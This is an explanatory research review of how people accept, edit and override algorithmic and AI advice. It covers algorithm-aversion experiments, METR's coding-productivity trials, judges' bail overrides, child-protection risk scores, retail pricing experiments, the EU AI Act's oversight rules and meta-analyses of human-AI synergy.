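Logg's participants and Dietvorst's control group never saw their algorithm make a mistake, and most of the control group also chose the model. The aversion in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments was therefore a response to experience with a particular model. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it does not show.

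The two teams also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Logg's participants weighed advice labelled as an algorithm's against advice labelled as other people's, while most of Dietvorst's had to choose between an algorithm and themselves. People tend to give any advice too little weight. Logg's participants gave even the favoured algorithm a weight of only 0.45, although its estimate was an average of 415 guesses and should have had a weight close to 1. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own in a later experiment, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Dietvorst's participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

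Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. A newcomer who has no opinion and has not yet seen the tool fail is therefore likely to accept its answer, while an expert who has an opinion and has seen it fail is likely to reject it, sometimes wrongly.

Two reviews of many experiments suggest that the task matters too. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies in which people preferred AI to a human only if they thought it was more capable and the task did not require treating them as individuals. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy or job interviews. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If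 responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than one to the alternative about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They also argue that this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

### The right to change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a way to reduce the aversion. They asked people to forecast how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test, again as percentiles, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could change the forecasts within limits.

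| Experiment | What participants could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people in a university lab | Nothing | 32% |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 816 people online | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

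Nearly as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, although a change of 2 can do little for a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. Those who chose the model used only part of their allowance on average, moving forecasts by 1.3 percentiles when allowed 2 and by 5 when allowed 10. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm afterwards.

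The participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to greater use of the model, since in earlier research people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse. The benefit depended on the model being better than the participants. If the model were worse, letting people make small changes would persuade them to follow bad forecasts. A company could also win acceptance for a poor system by offering an edit button that changes almost nothing.

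The lab experiment also tested a fourth arrangement, in which people saw the model's forecast first and could then give any answer. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for the people who could not change the model, all of whom made their forecasts without seeing its answers. The researchers suggest that people anchored on the model's forecast. A user who seems to accept an AI's answer may therefore have started from it without forming an opinion of their own.

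### When correcting a system lowers trust in it

Asking people to correct an algorithm can reduce their trust in it, even if being allowed to edit it makes them like it more. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found this in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They had 153 online workers review 90 images on which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and had deliberately made 18 of the 90 images wrong.

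All the workers marked each image as right or wrong. About half also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections. A 45-second pause between rounds made the learning seem real. Over the three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some workers, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

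The workers who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether its accuracy had risen, stayed the same or fallen. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise when the system improved after corrections. They suggest that people remember the errors they repair better than the many images that need no work, because repairs take effort. Making corrections had a modest effect, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in perceived accuracy and 5% of the variation in trust.

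The conflict with Dietvorst's result may come from different incentives. Dietvorst's participants chose whether to change a forecast, and the change affected their pay. Honeycutt's workers had to fix every error to improve a system they would never use again. The experiments also measured different things, choosing a tool and rating its reliability, and people can choose a tool they rate as unreliable.

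It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the Honeycutt experiment. Until someone does, a small effect from a single sample of online workers is weak grounds for removing a feedback button. Honeycutt and colleagues call for a comparison with optional feedback, which most products use and which could have a different effect.

### Programmers who rejected most suggestions and kept the tool

The best evidence on whether programmers keep, edit or discard code written by AI comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they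 could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running the Claude models of the time.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. All said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings analysed, developers with access to AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

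The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although algorithm aversion would suggest that people abandon a tool they have watched fail more than half the time. Perhaps the freedom to edit or discard each suggestion made the errors tolerable, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments. Some developers also told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, which could make a slower tool worth keeping. Unlike Logg's professional forecasters, who lost accuracy by ignoring good advice, these experts lost time by asking for advice they mostly could not use.

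The researchers found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The projects were old and large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked the knowledge of unwritten rules that the developers had built up over the years. Developers also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. By contrast, one developer who had never worked with a programming feature estimated that AI had saved three hours on it.

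This fits with studies that found larger gains for less experienced workers. Becker and colleagues include among these *Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 study of customer service staff by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A new employee who does not know the answer to a customer's question gains a lot from a decent suggestion, whereas a veteran often already has a better answer and wastes time reading the suggestion.

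### What METR found later

The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The experiment covered 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut their time by 18%, with a margin of error from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% saving, with a margin of error from a 15% saving to a 9% loss. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

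The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on 30 of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then cuts the total from 200 hours to 170, a saving of 15%. If the developer holds back 20 of the 30 tasks AI speeds up, the measured total falls from 160 hours to 150, a saving of about 6%.

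The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model further. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, the design measures the gain from a better model but not the gain over working without AI.

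Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap makes sense because AI encourages people to do quick extra tasks that matter little, such as building a dashboard that nobody needed. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial without their noticing. The two groups were different people doing different work, but METR also doubts the larger claims in the survey. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

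### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Companies that sell AI tools can easily count how often users press "accept", but that count doesn't measure the quality of the output or users' trust in it. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions to each of two users, and 700 are right. If one user reads carefully and the other accepts more or less at random, both could still accept 700 suggestions.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
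|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 700) | 630 (90%) | 483 (69%) |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (of 300) | 240 (80%) | 93 (31%) |
| All suggestions accepted (of 1,000) | 690 (69%) | 690 (69%) |

Both users accept 69% of suggestions, but the careless one lets through 207 errors and the careful one lets through 60. A rising rate is also ambiguous. If the tool improves until 900 of its 1,000 suggestions are right, the careful user accepts 830 suggestions without reviewing any differently. If the tool stays the same and the careful user gets tired, their rate may also rise to 83%.

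Users also mean different things by accepting a suggestion. One developer in METR's first trial described accepting the AI's code as a starting point, then doing a lot of work to simplify it. Others accept code because they plan to test it later, or accept it without ever reading it, like the Claude Code users who turn off permission checks. Rejection doesn't reliably show distrust either, since a programmer may turn down correct code because it breaks the project's conventions.

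One improvement is to measure *survival*, the share of accepted text still there after a day or a month. This accounts for later edits and deletions, which the acceptance rate misses. If a user accepts 44 of 100 suggestions of equal length and a third of that text is gone within a week, about 29 suggestions' worth remains. But survival is an imperfect measure of quality, because bad code can remain when nobody reads it and a useful script may be deleted after one use.

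Reviewers provide another check after a user accepts a suggestion. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and *merge requests*, in which programmers ask colleagues to add a change to the shared code, rose by 23%. The rate at which companies finished planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The share of merge requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* adds that the average time to review and merge a request rose from 7 days to 10.5.

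A programmer's acceptance rate would not have shown any of this, because the code that colleagues sent back had already been accepted by somebody. The comparison suggests that some of the work created by accepting a suggestion falls on someone else. It does not prove that the AI's code was worse, since reviewers with more to read might also take longer and companies adopting agents may have changed in other ways.

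The most informative measure counts correct acceptance and correct rejection separately, as the table does. This requires knowing which suggestions were right. A company can have experts check a random sample afterwards, or plant known errors and see who catches them, as the vendor did for Anthropic. Honeycutt and colleagues note that some researchers measure reliance by how often users agree with a system's wrong answers, while others count agreement with all its answers. Only the first measure separates over-reliance from sensible use of a good tool, but it requires enough wrong answers. If a tool errs once in 200 suggestions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five errors, too few to tell a careful user from a careless one.

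## Do human overrides make decisions better?

A programmer who rejects a good code suggestion loses a few minutes, but a judge who wrongly overrides a risk score may jail a harmless person or free someone who goes on to commit a crime. Courts, child protection agencies and employers still let their staff override models, mainly because people have information that models lack. A judge may read that a defendant is in treatment for addiction, and a buyer at a fashion retailer may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data.

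Overrides can also make decisions worse, because people add noise and bias. They decide similar cases differently from one day to the next, give weight to facts that don't help predict the outcome, and sometimes treat one group more harshly than another. Whether overrides help overall depends on whether their benefits outweigh these harms in a given job.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are correct. If a model recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains them, exactly one of the two is right, so a correct override removes an error and an incorrect one adds an error. If 40 of a judge's 100 overrides are correct, the judge has removed 40 errors and added 60, so the court makes 20 more errors than if it had followed the model every time.

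A person can know a good deal and still fail this test. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases. Random overrides would be correct 20% of the time, so a judge whose overrides are correct 40% of the time is finding the model's errors at twice the rate of chance. The court would still do better without the overrides, because 60% of them are wrong.

The 50% mark assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose an insurer's model recommends refusing treatment to some patients, a doctor overrides 100 of these refusals, and 40 of the overrides are correct. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong payment, the doctor has prevented harm equal to 160 wrong payments and made 60. Overrides are worthwhile when the share of correct ones exceeds

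1/(1 + k),

where k is how many times worse the corrected error is than the error a mistaken override introduces. With k = 4, the share has to exceed only 20%.

### When only one decision has a visible outcome

The test only works if we know whether the human or the model was right, and in many jobs the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. If a judge detains a defendant the model would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared in court if released. Employers likewise don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed.

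In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. More than half of these overrides detained someone the algorithm would have released, so no one can observe whether those defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

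Leaving those cases out would probably make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If judges tend to detain the riskier people among those with low scores, the low scorers who remain free will look safer than low scorers as a whole.

A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct because fewer defendants are free. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge freed 83% of defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct with what would have followed if the court had freed the 83% with the lowest scores.

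No judge freed exactly the low-scoring group that the algorithm would have freed, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, which makes it possible to estimate the result of doing so. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who free 80% of the group see 12% of those freed miss court or get arrested, and that judges who free 90% see 14%. Extending that line to 100% gives an estimate of 16% if the court freed the whole group. If a judge frees the same share of all defendants as the algorithm would, and 18% of those freed miss court or get arrested, that judge has done 2 points worse than the algorithm would have.

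### Bail judges

The judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Since the court released 83% of defendants, that comes to roughly 750 additional cases over three and a half years. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% could have done better by choosing whom to override at random.

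The other 10%, only about six of the 62 judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The city could not easily reserve overrides for these judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and, as far as the recorded facts show, for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The good judges did better than the model of their decisions, so something else they considered was helping. The bad judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that whatever else they considered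 added mostly noise.

In a survey, the less accurate judges put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges stressed mental health, substance abuse and money. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and overreacted to news. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

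One objection is that judges may have good reasons for a decision that are unrelated to misconduct, such as a defendant's sick child. The city's law bars judges from considering such reasons at the bail stage, so the study counts decisions based on them as mistakes. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime as misconduct. The findings would apply less easily to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

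Recommendations also influence judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, another study of bail, compared cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. Presumably a judge who frees someone on the algorithm's advice expects less blame if it goes wrong.

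### Hiring managers

Employers face the same missing outcomes, since nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have worked out. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. In an early version of the paper, Li, Hoffman and Kahn report that the test was introduced at different times across 131 locations, which let the researchers compare locations that already had it with those that did not.

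The researchers judged the overrides by comparing managers who faced similar pools of applicants. If managers were using good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers, but on average they hired worse ones.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways, or may have wanted something the researchers did not measure. Still, the finding agrees with the result for most bail judges, whose incentives are quite different.

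### Child protection

The most encouraging results come from child protection agencies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from county records. The highest scores for the risk of foster care placement trigger a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

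After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so some workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and checked how workers had responded. The fault was a rare chance to study how workers respond to wrong scores, because an agency could not ethically show them on purpose.

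Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The agency then opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports that should have scored higher and 15% of the others. When investigation should have been mandatory, workers were equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

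Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked mandatory by mistake. Below the top scores, there was no clear sign that they discounted inflated scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the fact that workers could still look up the original records, which had the correct values, and had learned to read them before the score existed. Both would help with bad inputs. The study provides less evidence about cases in which the data are right but the model draws the wrong conclusion, because it uses the model's own output as the standard for a correct score.

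The workers may also have in effect corrected wrong scores without noticing the errors, by ignoring middling scores and reading the file instead. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. That would explain why Allegheny's workers did so well on reports that scored 11 to 15.

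*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in Colorado that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning and had minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. In some cases they could consult a risk score, which they were free to disregard. They looked at it in at least 73% of those cases.

Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated a family. Injury-related hospital visits fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams could see the score. The agency investigated the same share of families as before but chose them better. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by half. Black children with low scores had been investigated more often than other low-scoring children,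 and that gap closed when teams saw the score. By contrast, in earlier work by Albright that Grimon and Mills cite, bail judges' overrides were less lenient towards Black defendants.

The trial compared teams with a score to teams without one, so it measures the benefit of the score more directly than the benefit of overriding it. To assess overrides, Grimon and Mills estimated the best that the algorithm could have done alone. The teams' results compared favourably with that estimate, but the estimate was imprecise, so overrides may have made little difference to harm. There is better evidence about decisions not to investigate children with high scores. Teams tended to make these decisions about children who later came to little harm, so a rule forcing them to investigate every high score would probably not have helped.

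### Prices and stock

Retailers can block overrides at random and compare the profits, an experiment that courts cannot run. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Every week, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a category can replace it with a deeper one. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

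The first experiment covered 32,897 products and lasted 15 days. For safety, it included only the half of the managers' discounts that the company's forecasts rated least profitable. The second covered about 650,000 products, lasted 13 days, and blocked the managers' discounts regardless of their forecast profitability.

| Effect of blocking managers' discounts | Discounts with poor forecasts | All discounts |
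|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The right-hand column covers only the products that managers had tried to discount. The profit figure in the first experiment is probably so large because these products had been earning very little.

In the second experiment, blocking the discounts with above-median forecasts reduced profit. Blocking the others seemed to increase it, but that result could have been chance. Blocking every override would therefore remove good discounts along with bad ones. Huelden and colleagues suggest allowing only the overrides that the forecast rates well. The experiments measured actual profits, and the forecasts did separate better discounts from worse ones, so the suggestion has support from outside the model even though it uses the model to judge the people who correct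 it.

The managers were at a disadvantage because they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm set one for each. But they followed fashion closely and could react to a trend before it appeared in the data.

The pattern was similar at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, their overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. But they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. New products have little sales history, so the merchants' own knowledge was probably more useful for them.

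### Private information, feedback and time

Overrides in these studies helped most when the person had relevant information that the model lacked. The hotline workers had the correct records, the merchants knew about new products, and the best judges made sense of facts that the scoring system ignored. The less accurate judges had the same reports as the better ones, so extra information isn't enough. The information has to predict the outcome, and the person has to weigh it sensibly.

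People could learn which of their hunches are reliable if they regularly saw the results of their decisions, but most see a skewed sample. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a violent crime but never learns that a detained one would have caused no trouble. None of these studies compared staff who were given results with staff who were not, so the evidence for feedback is indirect.

Public pressure can make judges more cautious without making them better at identifying dangerous defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

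The evidence on time is also indirect. Bail hearings in the 2023 study usually took less than five minutes, and judges had generally decided beforehand from a written report. An average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 items, which helps explain why managers didn't set a separate price for each country. The Colorado teams also had only minutes per family, but each team had several people, and the score summarised the family's history for them. Their notes show more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody, and the gains were mostly in complicated cases. Saving staff from searching old records may be as useful as giving them a longer meeting.

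### A better model makes overriding harder

The bail and child protection tools are simple by today's standards. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct, so a reviewer who improves a mediocre model can make a good one worse. For example, if a reviewer reverses half of a model's wrong yes-or-no answers and 10% of its right ones, accuracy rises from 70% to 78% for a mediocre model but falls from 95% to 88% for a good one.

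| Per 1,000 cases | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 25 |
| Right answers the reviewer overrides | 80 | 95 |
| Change in correct decisions | +20 | −70 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. To be useful with the better model, they would have to override fewer than 2.6% of its right answers while still catching half of the wrong ones. People object less often when errors are rare, as in the baggage-screening experiments, but they also catch fewer errors.

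Coding agents may already have reached this point, since Claude Code users probably refuse far more harmless commands than dangerous ones. Needless refusals usually do little harm, so they can still be worth accepting where a dangerous command would do serious damage.

Newer models could also reduce the advantage people get from private information. The bail algorithm was crude, but Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Its main limitation was using only a few recorded facts. The judges had little information beyond a written report of the charges and the pretrial officer's concerns. A current language model could read that report too, but a new study would have to test whether it would handle such details as well as the best judges or overreact to them as the other judges did.

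### Laws that presume overrides work

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that a person with the power to override will use it well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The text, as reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

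These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027, but those dates are now December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that a system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate provision. A hiring tool that a company starts selling in early 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 unless its design changes significantly.

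Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, which is easier to check than whether their overrides improve decisions. The city's bail arrangement would appear to satisfy much of Article 14. Judges knew how the scores worked, saw the factors behind them and could disregard them for any reason, yet most judges made decisions worse when they overrode the scores. Awareness of automation bias would not have helped, since their problem was bad overrides.

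In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame to the person at the end of the process, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

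People sometimes do the job well, as in Allegheny County and Colorado. This weakens Green's general pessimism but supports the proposed remedy, because such large differences between workplaces are a reason to test each one. An agency can't test its staff's overrides before they have used the tool, but it can start with a randomised pilot, as the Colorado county did.

Another reply is that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several others, including accountability and respect for the dignity of the person affected. A patient may want a doctor to answer for a refusal even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software. That is a fair reason for a rule, but bad overrides still do harm, which in the bail case was about 750 additional incidents. A legislature that accepts that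 much harm for the sake of accountability should say that it is doing so.

American rules on health insurance are easier to defend because they require human review only of denials. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review denials that involve medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The director can turn a denial into an approval, but the law doesn't require anyone to review approvals. If a wrong denial is four times as bad as a wrong approval, the director's overrides do more good than harm as long as more than 20% of them are right.

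Human reviewers may spend very little time on each case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor working at that speed would add almost no information to the decision, even if the law required independent judgement.

Regulators could ask insurers how long reviews take, how many recommended denials the doctors reverse, and how many of the remaining denials are overturned on appeal. Appeals would give an incomplete count of wrong denials because many patients never file one. An insurer could get a better estimate by sending a random sample of denials to a second doctor who cannot see the model's recommendation or the first doctor's decision.

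## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

An insurer that sends a sample of denials to a second doctor can estimate how often its reviewers and its model are wrong together, but not whether they do better together than either would alone. Companies usually check whether staff do better with the AI than without it. When the model is good, staff could pass that test by copying all its answers. Passing it shows augmentation, but synergy requires the pair to beat the AI alone as well.

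### Fake reviews and birds

Cabrera and colleagues ran the same experiment on several tasks, keeping the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compare two of those tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
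| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 points on the birds, so without the AI-alone results, the review tool would look more successful. But on the reviews, people using the AI were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, while on the birds they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The AI misclassified 27 of every 100 bird pictures, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of those errors to reach 90% accuracy.

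Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The result for the reviews may have a simpler explanation, which is that participants working alone did barely better than chance and so knew almost nothing that could help the AI.

### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 results. To compare results on different scales, they converted each one into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

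On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, the pair did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone. Users can therefore find a tool most helpful on tasks that the AI would do better without them.

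The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, which covers about 85% of the results, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine details that AI fills in well.

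In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person saw the AI's output and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the range, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support any conclusion.

The overall average is also a poor predictor of results in any one workplace. About 98% of the variation among the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the factors the researchers examined explain only some of it.

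### The update for generative AI

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using an almost entirely different set of studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from people alone (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
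| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average difference from the better of the two (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same. The shortfall looks larger, but the two estimates' confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so it may not have grown.

People again gained more from the AI when it was better than they were. Dividing the sub-tasks between the person and the AI was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations from the AI were associated with more augmentation, although the 2024 review had found no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as a source of hypotheses, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests and the factors overlap across studies. The link between divided work and synergy has a p-value of 0.031, and a value that low would occur in about one in 32 tests of factors that made no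 difference.

AI agents did nearly all the work on the update. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring but not conclusive. If one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would still turn up none about 4% of the time. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples.

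A bigger weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did alone. For the other 397, there is no way to tell whether the person added anything, and the 54 may not be typical. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, but a clear shortfall remains.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because luck partly determines whether the person or the AI scores higher alone. If the two are equally good and each average comes from 50 measurements, the higher average is expected to overstate their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is too little to explain a shortfall of 0.35.

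*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved greatly since then, and the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. On tasks where today's models outperform people, synergy is probably harder to achieve than these averages suggest.

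### Did the experiments let people learn?

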